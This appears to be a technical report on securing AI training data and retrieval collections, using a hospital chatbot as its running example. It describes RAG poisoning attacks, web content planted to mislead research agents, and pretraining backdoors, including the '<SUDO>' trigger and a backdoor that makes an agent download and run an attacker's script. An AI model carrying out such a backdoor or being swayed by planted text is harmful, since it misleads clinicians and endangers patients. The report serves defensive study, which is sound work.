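If the certificate lists the values in order, and a and p are public, anyone can search for the two tokens that satisfy this equation. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, there are only 10 billion pairs to try, and for a large enough p usually just one will fit. Repeating this along the sequence would recover the text. A trainer with confidential data would need a version that keeps these values secret.

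Liu and Sharma also make no claims about the starting weights, so a company could train on the report first and begin the certified run afterwards. A company that trains a model from scratch can rule this out by generating the starting weights from a seed it committed to in advance. For a fine-tuned model, the hospital would need the same evidence about the base model. Data could also be hidden in the training program, so the system records the program's size.

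### What works at the scale of leading models

| Evidence | Largest model tested | Cost to the trainer | Cost of checking | Whom or what the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed claim | None, but size hardly matters | Hashing and signing | Hashing the model | The signer |
| Secure hardware, protecting only data selection and settings | Not reported | 3–6% more time | Checking a signature | The chip's maker, the enclave and the training code |
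| Replay of 1% of updates | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time | One pass through the certificate | The scrambled checking program |
| Zero-knowledge proof of each LoRA update | 13 billion weights | About 1,000 times the update | 14–31% of the proving time | The cryptography and its software |
| Combined zero-knowledge proof, LoRA only | Not reported | 17–31 seconds per update | About 0.2 seconds | The cryptography and its software |

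Signed claims are the only option here that a developer could apply to a leading model today without much difficulty. Zero-knowledge proofs are far too slow to cover training one from scratch. If proving took 1,000 times as long as training, proving a one-month run would take 83 years on the same hardware. Proving changes to all the weights would probably also take longer than proving LoRA updates. Liu and Sharma mention a 2026 proposal for proving such runs with dedicated hardware, but describe it as a formal sketch.

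Secure hardware and sampled replay add little enough overhead to be plausible at that scale, but they have only been tested at much smaller ones. Replay also depends on getting the same result twice. Computers can round numbers differently when they add them in a different order, and this is harder to control across thousands of GPUs than across two. Allowing for these differences would again let a dishonest trainer make small changes undetected.

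If the company retrains a hosted model after the certified run, the model's hash changes, but the hospital can't see this if it only sends questions over the internet. It would need proof that each answer came from the certified weights. Such proofs have become much faster to produce. Xia and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed almost 15 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-weight model. A newer system they cite, from the vendor Attestable, is fast enough for a chatbot, handling 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion weights.

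A hospital buying a chatbot built on a leading model could reasonably ask for a signed claim about the fine-tuning and, if the model is small enough, a replay certificate or a zero-knowledge proof for that stage. The hospital would still have to trust the developer's account of what data went into the base model.

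## Document collections used for retrieval

The hospital can inspect its own retrieval collection, though not the data behind a base model, and can refuse any guideline that lacks a valid signature from the society or agency that wrote it. That check protects only the PDF file, which the chatbot doesn't read directly.

### Where the signature stops

A hospital's chatbot reads chunks of text that the hospital's software has extracted from a signed PDF and stored with their embeddings in a searchable database. The publisher's signature doesn't protect the extracted text, so anyone who can write to the database can change a dose there while the PDF's signature stays valid. They could also alter only a chunk's embedding, so that the search never finds the chunk or finds it for the wrong questions.

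The hospital can close this gap by signing the chunks itself. Kapelinski and Kreutz, in *RAGtrap*, describe a program that signs a record for each chunk as it enters the collection. The record contains the chunk's web address, its supplier, the hash of its text and the time. Each signature takes about 56 microseconds and each record takes up 575 bytes, so the hospital's 385,000 chunks would need about 21 seconds and 220 megabytes. The software has to check the signature and recompute the chunk's hash, because someone could attach a genuine record to a different chunk.

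To trace an answer back to a signed edition, the hospital needs more than this:

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Hash of the signed PDF | Finding the exact edition and its signature |
| Extraction program and version | Repeating the extraction to look for errors |
| The chunk's position in the document | Reading the passage in context |
| Hash of the chunk's text | Detecting altered text |
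| Embedding model, and hash of the embedding | Detecting an altered embedding or a mismatched model |
| Index version | Knowing which chunks the search could have found |
| For each answer: the question, the chunks retrieved, the language model and its settings | Knowing what the model read |

A chunk's position in its source document matters because a correct sentence can mislead when read out of context. A chunk might contain "5 mg twice daily" while the heading that limits this dose to adults is in the previous chunk.

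Suppose a nurse reports that the chatbot recommended 50 mg of a drug instead of 5 mg. Staff look up the chunks behind the answer, recompute their hashes and compare them with the recorded ones. If one doesn't match, somebody has altered the database. If they all match but a chunk has 50 mg where the PDF has 5.0 mg, the extraction program lost a decimal point. If the PDF itself has 50 mg, staff check its signature and call the publisher. If every source has 5 mg, the language model made the mistake.

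These records show which chunks the model received, but not whether it used them. A model can answer from its training and still cite a chunk. Staff can test for this by removing the chunk and asking the same question again, though an unchanged answer could also mean that another chunk contained the same information. *Policy-Governed RAG* (Le Ray, 2025) proposes giving each answer a signed receipt for its evidence, which auditors can check later, but this is a design study and not a tested product.

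Signing chunks also can't show that the search returned the right ones. Many indexes save time by sorting embeddings into groups and searching only the groups nearest to the question, so even a search that is run correctly can miss a relevant chunk. If an outside company runs the search, it could also use an old index or skip part of the work. *VERIF* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a zero-knowledge proof that a service picked the right groups, scored every chunk in them and returned the best matches from the promised snapshot. A hospital that runs its own database has less need for such a proof.

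### How few false documents it takes

The best-known attack on retrieval collections is PoisonedRAG, which adds five false texts for each question the attacker wants the system to get wrong. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it succeeded for 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, a standard test set. With 100 target questions, the attacker adds 500 texts to the set's roughly 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, or about one for every 5,400.

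The size of the collection gave so little protection because the model reads only what the search returns. If the search returns five passages and all are false, the millions of others make no difference. Adding documents helps only if some of them match the question better than the false ones do.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect, though not always as strongly. Kapelinski and Kreutz gave the top five passages for each of 100 questions to a different, smaller model, which returned the attacker's answer for 98 of them. In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) retrieved 50 passages per question, and the attack succeeded for 67%, 87% and 64% of questions in three test sets. Five false passages probably have less influence among 50, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

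PoisonedRAG assumes that the attacker knows the question in advance. This requirement is easy to meet in a hospital, where anyone can guess that staff will ask about the dose of a common drug. Not all attacks require this knowledge. In 31 of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues examined, the attacker targets future questions or stored records that are still unknown.

Newer attacks use a single document per question. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, tested one on four language models with 4 to 8 billion weights. It did at least as well as two earlier single-document attacks, CorruptRAG and AuthChain, and beat the best of its rivals by up to 11 percentage points. The success rates look alarming until one compares them with the size of the collections:

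| Test set | Passages in the full collection | Genuine passages in the test | False documents in the test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 115–127 | 100 | 86–91% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 200 | 100 | 74–80% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 9,139 | 100 | 61–63% |

In the Natural Questions test, nearly half of the documents in the collection were false. The attack succeeded least often in MS-MARCO, where about 1% of the documents were false, but the questions also differ between sets, so collection size may not be the reason. By default, the same AI model wrote the false documents and judged whether the attack had worked. The results show that one document can change an answer once the search has found it, but not how often the search would find it among millions of others. Lu and colleagues left testing defences to future work.

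Both attacks assume that the attacker can add documents to the collection, and Lu and colleagues don't examine how often real systems allow this. At the hospital, an attacker might steal a password for the shared folder, or plant a file on a website from which the hospital downloads automatically. Neither would work if the software admitted only documents signed by approved publishers, unless the attacker also had a publisher's key. Signing offers less protection for documents from the hospital's own departments, because many employees can write them and someone has to sign them.

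### Four defences for the collection itself

Researchers have paid much more attention to attacking collections than to controlling what goes into them. Xu and colleagues classified 135 studies published up to 30 April 2026, 64 of them mainly about attacks and 56 mainly about defences. In 42 of the attack papers, the attacker starts by poisoning the collection. Only four of the defence papers are mainly about the collection's integrity, provenance or repair.

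The imbalance is real, but the exact count depends on which studies the reviewers included and how they classified them. They chose most of the 135 studies from 552 that qualified. They classified *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) by its later version, which checks numerical claims after retrieval. The first version compared poisoned collections to attacks on the software supply chain and attached signed attestations to documents. Kapelinski and Kreutz report that in that version's tests, no outside attack succeeded, but an insider who edited documents in place succeeded 17.5% of the time.

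Two of the four defences try to protect the collection in advance. *D-RAG* (Andersen, Avalos and colleagues) replaces the single database with several, each run by a community of experts in one subject. When someone proposes a document, the experts compare it with its sources and vote. If at least 70% approve, the document enters the database and its hash goes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single member can rewrite. A second group of computers retrieves and ranks documents for each question.

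This is the only one of the four in which people judge documents before they are admitted, and it could suit a collection of 1,000 guidelines. Andersen and colleagues measured how well language models ranked documents for six questions and how long the system took, but they didn't test it against poisoned documents. One question took two minutes with 20 computers and five minutes with 100, although the test ran their work in sequence and a real network would do much of it at the same time. Voting took under 0.6 seconds, not counting the time experts need to read. The system also hides who proposed each document, to prevent bias, so if one member turned out to be malicious, the others would struggle to find everything that member had proposed.

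Proof-Carrying Answers gives each chunk a cryptographic code, so that software can trace an answer back to its chunks and refuse to answer if someone has tampered with them. The speaker in Mindstone's *Proof-Carrying Answers (PCA)*, a transcript of a talk about the method, hopes it will stop 58–60% of attacks. The method can't detect a document that was already false when it entered the collection, which is the kind PoisonedRAG adds.

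The other two defences start after someone has reported a wrong answer. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced RAGForensics, which retrieves the passages for the question again and has a language model judge whether each one is poisoned. It then repeats the search without the poisoned passages, because others may have ranked just below them, and stops when it finds no poisoned passages in the top results.

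*Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that names Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. A user reports the question and the answer, and the system looks for the texts responsible. It scores each candidate on its search ranking, its relevance to the question and its influence on the answer, then separates the suspicious group from the rest.

Kapelinski and Kreutz ran both methods on the same 1,000 passages, half of them poisoned, using a small local model. RAGForensics found 96% of the poisoned passages but also flagged 13% of the genuine ones. The method from *Who Taught the Lie?* found nearly all the poisoned passages and flagged 1% of the genuine ones. RAGForensics might have done better with the larger hosted model that its developers used. A hospital that automatically deleted every flagged passage could still lose a lot of correct guidance.

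### Removing everything from one source

After finding the false passage behind one answer, staff still need to find what else the same attacker supplied. RAGtrap's records let them look up the passage's hash and remove everything from the same source. To test this, Kapelinski and Kreutz made 206 documents, each mixing genuine passages with three from an attacker, much as a web page might contain hostile comments. Deleting every affected document removed 1,290 passages, of which 672 (52%) were genuine. Deleting by source removed only the attacker's 618. This perfect result was guaranteed because the researchers had labelled every passage with its true source. In practice, the hospital would have to know which comments on a page came from the same person.

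The lookup also needs the exact text. When the researchers slightly rewrote half of the poisoned passages, to imitate text copied from an answer log or reformatted after the search, the share the lookup could trace fell from 99% to 50%. Recording each chunk's identifier with the answer avoids this problem, because staff can then use the identifier to fetch the stored text. Five of the 500 poisoned passages also appeared word for word under another source's name, and the system left these unattributed.

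### Judging documents by agreement

Many other defences compare a document with the others that the search returned, ignoring where it came from. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) runs a separate language model on the question with each document in turn, and measures how the document shifts the model's internal state. If most documents shift it in a similar direction, the software drops the ones that don't. The researchers report low attack success, even against attackers who know how the filter works.

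They also prove that the filter removes every false document if fewer than half of the retrieved documents are false and the false ones differ enough from the rest. PoisonedRAG can break the first condition. In the data that Kapelinski and Kreutz used, the top ten results for each question included all five of its false passages, which is exactly half, so the guarantee wouldn't apply.

Bin Munir and colleagues check whether passages agree, search them for signs of known attacks and, if needed, compare them with what the language model learned in training. This cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3%, from 87% to 14% and from 64% to 4%. When attackers disguised their texts to avoid the filter, they succeeded for 32% of the Natural Questions targets. Running the comparison every time reduced this to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

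These filters can flag a genuine correction as an attack. When doctors reversed their advice on beta-blockers, the first revised guideline would have contradicted both the older documents and whatever a model had learned from them. A filter based on agreement could easily have dropped it. Bin Munir and colleagues try to avoid this by keeping passages that contain evidence of a legitimate update, but the false documents in *ToxicRAG* are presented as legitimate updates.

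A signature can distinguish the medical society's revision from the attacker's document, because the attacker can't sign as the society. It can't identify the error in the 2001 beta-blocker report, which was genuine but wrong. The hospital could therefore use signatures to decide which documents enter the collection, and have a pharmacist review documents that disagree instead of deleting them automatically.

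### When a guideline is withdrawn

Suppose the hospital signs version 41 of its index, which includes a guideline on blood thinners, on 1 March. On 10 March the society that wrote the guideline withdraws it because one of the doses is dangerous. On 12 March a nurse asks the chatbot about that drug, and it recommends the dangerous dose, even though every hash matches and both the society's signature on the PDF and the hospital's signature on the index are valid.

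The hospital could drop the version pin and always use whatever is on the society's website. The guideline would then disappear on 10 March, but anyone who took over the website could immediately put false guidelines into the chatbot. The hospital needs a way to remove old documents quickly without adding new ones unchecked.

A hospital can limit how long a withdrawn guideline stays in use by giving each document an expiry date, after which the search has to skip it. This works even if nobody at the hospital hears about the withdrawal. With a one-year limit, a guideline withdrawn at a random moment stays in use for another six months on average. A one-week limit cuts the average to three and a half days, but someone has to renew 1,000 guidelines every week. A program could handle the renewals if publishers offered signed lists of their current guidelines. Dokis, a small open-source tool,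 checks whether the sources behind an answer are fresh enough and can block passages from addresses that aren't on an approved list.

If the only guideline on a drug expires, the language model may answer from its training data, which could include the same dangerous advice. The software should tell the nurse that the guideline has expired instead of passing the question to the model without it.

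A signed revocation list is faster, since staff can add the guideline's hash as soon as they hear of the withdrawal. The software then has to find every chunk made from that PDF and any saved answers that used those chunks. RAGtrap's records identify the chunks, but Kapelinski and Kreutz leave clearing saved answers to the host system. Their method of revoking a whole source would be too broad, because it would delete all of the society's guidelines and reject its later ones, including the correction.

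An attacker who can block the hospital's updates could keep an old revocation list in use. The list therefore needs its own short expiry period, so that the software can raise an alarm when no new list arrives.

The hospital can also number each edition, or epoch, of the whole index and sign a statement giving its number, the root hash of its contents and an expiry date. On 10 March, staff remove the guideline's chunks, about 385 for an average document, and sign epoch 42. They can reuse all the other embeddings. The chatbot's software rejects any epoch older than the newest it has received, so an attacker can't bring back epoch 41.

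The hospital keeps epoch 41 in an archive that the chatbot can't search. If a patient was harmed on 9 March, investigators can still find out which text the chatbot used. Erasing the guideline completely would have destroyed that evidence.

### Answers from the live web

A chatbot that searches the web has no index to sign in advance. Deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a report with citations, depend on whatever the pages contain when the agents read them.

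Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that different searches often lead to the same few pages, so using many searches may not protect an agent from one bad page. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open research agents. Sites where users write the content, such as Reddit and Wikipedia, supplied 17–23% of the addresses the agents retrieved and 12.1% of the citations in reports by Google's Gemini Deep Research. For one group of 11 questions comparing products, an agent retrieved the same YouTube video every time.

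An attacker who adds text to one of these pages can therefore affect many questions without knowing their exact wording. The researchers tested this by changing the search results that the open agents received, leaving the websites untouched. In one example, a single sentence on a Reddit page led an agent to recommend a restaurant that didn't exist.

When as few as 13 words were added to one page, the altered text reached the agent in 57–76% of runs. According to the paper's abstract, 38–51% of all reports then cited the text. The introduction gives the same range for mentions of the attacker's product, but only among runs in which the altered text reached the agent. If the introduction is correct, the product would appear in roughly 22–39% of all reports. When agents read whole Reddit threads instead of short search extracts, the rate among affected runs was 30–53%, although the added text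 made up at most 4% of the thread.

The researchers couldn't run the full attack on commercial agents without planting false text on the real web, so these rates apply only to open agents. After an early version of the paper appeared, several online communities reported that people were posting text intended to manipulate AI answers. One of them, a forum about medical supplements, changed its moderation rules. In a simulation with 460 questions about risky supplements, one altered page led agents to recommend a made-up compound 10% of the time.

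Leaving out all pages written by users stopped the attack but made the reports worse, and simple filters didn't reliably detect the added text. *ReliabilityRAG* proposes using a page's search ranking as a sign of reliability, since search companies have spent decades fighting ranking manipulation. That should help against a new site set up by an attacker, but it helps much less against a comment on a popular page, because the comment benefits from the page's existing ranking. A list of approved websites has a similar weakness, because approving a site like Reddit includes anything its millions of users post.

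An agent can at least save each page it reads, with the time and a hash. If a comment on the page leads to a wrong answer, someone can then find the cause even after a moderator has deleted the comment, though saving the page doesn't prevent the error.

### How often chatbots repeat the Pravda network

The pro-Kremlin Pravda network, whose articles DFRLab found in Common Crawl, can also reach chatbots through live search. Researchers disagree about how much influence it has. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network in 33% of 450 answers. The test covered 15 claims, and 56 of the answers linked to the network's articles.

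Later that year, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues published much lower figures in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. Of 416 answers from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda websites, usually with a warning that the source was unverified or disputed.

The two studies are closer on links (about 12% and 8%) than on repeated claims. The questions probably explain part of the remaining gap. NewsGuard chose claims the network was known to spread, and some of its prompts were leading or imitated a user who wanted to produce propaganda, so its 33% is a poor estimate of what ordinary users see. Both studies tested chatbots that their makers have since replaced.

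Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite the network mainly on subjects that reliable sites have hardly covered, and that this doesn't show successful manipulation. But a network that publishes millions of articles can cover many such subjects, whether or not its operators aim for them. Developers can block its websites, but searches on those subjects may then return nothing reliable, and the chatbot should tell the user so.

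## The security case for curated first-party corpora

Blocking the Pravda network's websites immediately stops a chatbot from citing their articles, but it doesn't remove what a model learned by training on them. This is one reason to train on data that the developer controls instead of text scraped from the open web. The NSA and its partners advise organisations that can't vet crawled data to avoid it for now.

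### Control and selection

The phrase "curated first-party data" combines two separate properties. A corpus is first-party if the developer produced it, commissioned it or got it directly from the source, and controls it. It is curated if somebody selected its contents by a stated standard. A corpus can have either property without the other:

| | Selected | Not selected |
|---|---|---|
| The developer controls it | A medical publisher's licensed archive | Raw logs of users' conversations with a chatbot |
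| Someone else controls it | FineWeb, a crawl that Hugging Face filtered for quality | A Common Crawl archive as collected |

Raw logs are hard to secure because users decide what to type, even though the developer owns the servers and can stop anyone from altering the stored conversations. An attacker with a free account can add text to the logs more easily than to Wikipedia, where an editor might remove it. A licensed archive of forum posts has the same weakness, because the developer's contract is with the forum's owner and strangers wrote the posts. The filters applied to a web crawl mostly select well-formed, useful-looking text, which an attacker can also write.

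Security depends on who can add text that the model will learn from and whether anyone checks that text first. Owning the storage protects the text only after it has been added.

### The argument

The security case for a controlled corpus has four premises:

1. A small number of documents can change a model's behaviour.
2. Outsiders can get documents into a web crawl.
3. Filters and tests don't reliably find them.
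4. Fewer people can write to a corpus that the developer controls.

If all four premises are true, a developer who trains on a controlled corpus is less exposed to poisoning. Each has good evidence behind it, but the evidence comes from different attacks. An attack that needs very few documents may be easy to filter out, and one that gets through the filters may need far more documents than an outsider could plant.

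### 250 documents and a burst of gibberish

Earlier experiments usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would mean millions of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute conducted the study jointly.

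The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random. For the two smaller sizes, they also varied the amount of clean data. They trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger `<SUDO>` and 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured this with perplexity, which is high when a text's tokens are hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

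With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack didn't work with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked at least as well on the largest model, even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

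A likely reason is that only the poisoned documents contain the trigger, so more clean text doesn't change what the model learns should follow the trigger. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to answer harmful requests that included a trigger. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

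It is less certain that 250 documents would be enough for a leading model. Olmo 3's larger model trained on about 185 tokens per weight, while the highest ratio in these pretraining experiments was 40, and only for the two smaller sizes. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which would be about 0.000007% of Olmo 3's training mix.

The bigger gap is that the attack only makes the model produce gibberish, which is a nuisance. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning the model first. They didn't test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that produce unsafe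 code or get around safety rules.

### More harmful behaviour

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website. The attacker could change that script at any time, so the same backdoor could steal files one week and delete them the next.

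They tested two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily occur on that company's own computers. The table shows how often the finished agent produced the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts at the same task:

| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare characters as trigger |
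|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The success rate for a single attempt would be lower, but an attacker may need to succeed with only one of many users. Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced the command.

The documents behind these results were ordinary technical prose. One was a note about a software update, which mentioned in passing that a certain file path now requires the command. Documents that imitated an agent's conversations worked much less well. With the largest model and the file-path trigger, they succeeded for only 3.2% of tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose teaches the model a false fact, which clean training doesn't correct, while the imitation conversations teach a habit that clean conversations easily overwrite.

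However, the attack used about 500,000 documents. When the researchers cut this to 2,500, the largest model produced the command for 1.4% of tasks. That figure comes from one training run, and a run with 50,000 documents had a slightly lower rate, 0.8%, so the exact numbers mean little. These smaller tests used only the weaker trigger, the rare characters, so nobody yet knows how well a few thousand documents would work with the file-path trigger.

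Larger models were more vulnerable in this experiment, which is worrying because leading models are far larger. Graf and colleagues found nearly the opposite for an attack with a subtler aim. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data containing comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When the comments made up 0.1% of the tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After clean fine-tuning, this gap shrank from 19 percentage points to 2.6. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

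Later training can also remove a backdoor completely. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught them to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the refusals (2%) made attacks succeed more than 90% of the time when a request contained the trigger sentence "I need an honest answer, no games." The backdoor stopped working after clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

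Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same collection, and their backdoor survived. The collection is about harmful requests, so training on it may stop a model from answering them without stopping a model from running a bad command. That can't be the whole explanation, because Hu and colleagues also trained their agents on clean command-line tasks, which had little effect on the backdoor.

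### False medical claims

For a hospital, a model that gives wrong medical advice is a greater risk than one that produces gibberish. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) describes a simulated attack on The Pile, a popular training dataset. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a later review, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers.

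The effect was modest, but the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the standard medical tests, so a hospital that chose a chatbot by those scores would have no warning. NYU Langone, the lead researchers' institution, adds that an attacker could hide fake articles in a web page's code, where a crawler might collect them but visitors wouldn't see them. One of the team's examples was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthetic.

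Unlike a backdoor, this attack has no secret trigger. The false claims compete with every true statement on the same subject, so the share of false text probably matters more than the number of false documents. That would make common treatments harder to attack than rare ones. Spreading a false dose may take thousands of false pages if thousands of pages already describe the drug correctly, but a few might be enough for a drug that hardly anyone writes about.

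The researchers also tested software to catch the errors afterwards by comparing a model's answers with a database of known relationships between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but about one in five of the passages it flagged were harmless. It can't check claims the database doesn't cover.

### From a web page into the training data

Outsiders can add content to a web corpus by buying expired domains, timing edits to Wikipedia or leaving comments on other people's pages. Comments need the least preparation. Graf and colleagues found that 85.2% of the pages with comments used WordPress. They set up a WordPress site with the default settings that allow anonymous comments, and all three automated methods they tried could post to it without an account.

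Graf and colleagues also tested advertisements, which let anyone pay to put text on other people's pages. This route fails because a crawler like Common Crawl's saves a page before the advertisements load, so their text never enters the archive.

Anthropic argues that the attacker's main difficulty was always getting data into the training set, and that the exact number of documents matters less. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. The 250-document figure is therefore less important in practice, though many short documents are probably harder to notice than one enormous page.

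Souly and colleagues put their poison directly into the training data, so it skipped the filters that a real attacker's documents would have to get past. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, removing duplicates didn't help, since an attacker can vary the wording. Having a language model rewrite web text before training, as some developers do, removed the gibberish attack but kept about two thirds of the planted false claims.

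The evidence for the first three premises therefore doesn't fit together as neatly as the argument suggests:

| Attack | Amount of poison | Getting past filters | After clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents | Rewriting removes it | Not tested on a finished chatbot |
| Preferring one company | 0.001% of tokens, for a small effect | 5.5% of extracted comments passed | Mostly fades in the larger models |
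| Running the attacker's script | About 500,000 documents, for a strong effect | Not tested, but it reads like ordinary prose | Survives |

None of these experiments followed a harmful attack from a real website to a finished chatbot or agent. At the 0.13% success rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, planting 500,000 documents would take about 385 million attempts. Planting 2,500 would take about 1.9 million, which is plausible for a well-funded group with automated tools. However, the attack that used 2,500 documents hardly worked.

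The gaps in this evidence offer only limited reassurance. They will probably never be fully closed, because researchers can't ethically poison the live web and training a leading model just to test an attack would cost too much. Attacks have also improved quickly. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues suggested future research on backdoors that make agents take harmful actions, and a year later Hu and colleagues had built one.

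A better filter may also help less than it seems to. If it catches 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to get 25,000 to the filter. Someone might notice that many, but a program can write them at almost no cost. Anthropic points out that defenders have one advantage because attackers have to commit to their documents first, and developers can then inspect both the data and the trained model with methods the attackers didn't anticipate.

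### Campaigns against AI crawlers

Some people now openly try to poison models. Poison Fountain, a service that supplies websites with corrupted text for crawlers to collect, launched in January 2026. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that the corrupted text includes computer code with deliberate errors. The people behind the project write on its website that machine intelligence is a threat to the human species and that they want to damage it.

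There is no public evidence that Poison Fountain has made any trained model worse. Its poison has no secret trigger, so it has to compete with all the working code on the web. Developers can also run some of the code they collect and discard what fails, although this won't catch every error.

According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), a Reddit community devoted to AI poisoning gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026, and such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Such summaries draw on live web pages, so the false claim doesn't show that the groups had changed a model's weights. A developer that trained only on first-party data would have the same problem if its chatbot searched the web.

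### Insiders and suppliers

Even if a crawl is easy to poison, moving to a first-party corpus helps only if the people who can write to it are more trustworthy or easier to check. There are certainly fewer of them, but an employee can alter the training data directly, without getting past a crawler or a quality filter.

Poison Fountain may be an example of this risk. Landymore writes that a source told *The Register* its members work for major US AI companies, but nobody has confirmed this publicly. If it's true, people who want to damage AI models may already have access to some of the corpora that are supposed to be safer than the web.

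Attackers can also reach training data through suppliers. AI companies pay outside firms to recruit doctors, lawyers and other specialists who write and grade examples for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues warn that an attacker could infiltrate such a workforce, but note that researchers have studied this much less than attacks through the web.

Suppose a supplier employs 1,000 specialists who each write 100 examples, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being dishonest. The chance that at least one of them is dishonest is

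1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63, or 63%

That person's 100 examples would be more than the 90 that planted a backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*.

The supplier may also fail to find poisoned examples by screening. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged each example's quality, all on crowdsourced fine-tuning data. Most configurations found no poisoned examples, and the best one missed more than half. The poisoned examples looked like normal questions and answers on the subject, with no harmful content.

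In 2026 Mercor, which provides training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed a breach that began with an attack on LiteLLM, a widely used open-source tool. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor* reports that Meta stopped working with the company indefinitely and that the hackers posted samples of internal messages and videos. Social Media Today's *Meta pauses all contracts with Mercor after breach* says the hackers may also have compromised the data's integrity, but that the attack seemed designed to collect login details.

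Neither outlet reports any altered training data, so the breach is evidence of access, not poisoning. It does show how concentrated the risk can be. An attacker who could edit one supplier's files might reach several leading models at once, whereas a poisoned web page has to get through each developer's crawler and filters.

### When a model writes the data

A developer can also generate data with a language model, which avoids the risk of a dishonest specialist but requires trusting whoever made or prompted the model. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to love the United Kingdom and to give short answers to everyday questions. They then deleted every answer with a detectable trace of that opinion. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as "59°" for a temperature conversion. Other models trained on them still became much more likely to name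 the United Kingdom as a favourite.

The method worked for other subjects and on models from different companies, though unevenly. A dataset with a hidden bias toward Ronald Reagan had a 96% success rate on Qwen3-14B but only 6% on Gemma 4 12B, compared with zero for models trained on clean answers.

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on the data, and none consistently stopped the attack. One used an AI judge that had full details of how the attack worked and the opinion it promoted, and another used a different model to rewrite every answer. Questioning the finished model sometimes revealed that something was wrong, but less often when the opinion appeared only after a trigger.

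This result is a better argument for checking suppliers than for avoiding the web. It is weak evidence about web crawls, even though it appears to strongly support the premise that filters fail, because the poisoned model wrote every answer in the dataset in the main tests. A stranger who leaves comments on websites could never supply such a large share, but a data supplier could, and so could a developer's own staff if they generated the data with a compromised model.

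### Does a smaller corpus make each bad document count for more?

A controlled corpus is usually much smaller than a crawl, so each bad document makes up a larger share of it. Whether that matters depends on the attack.

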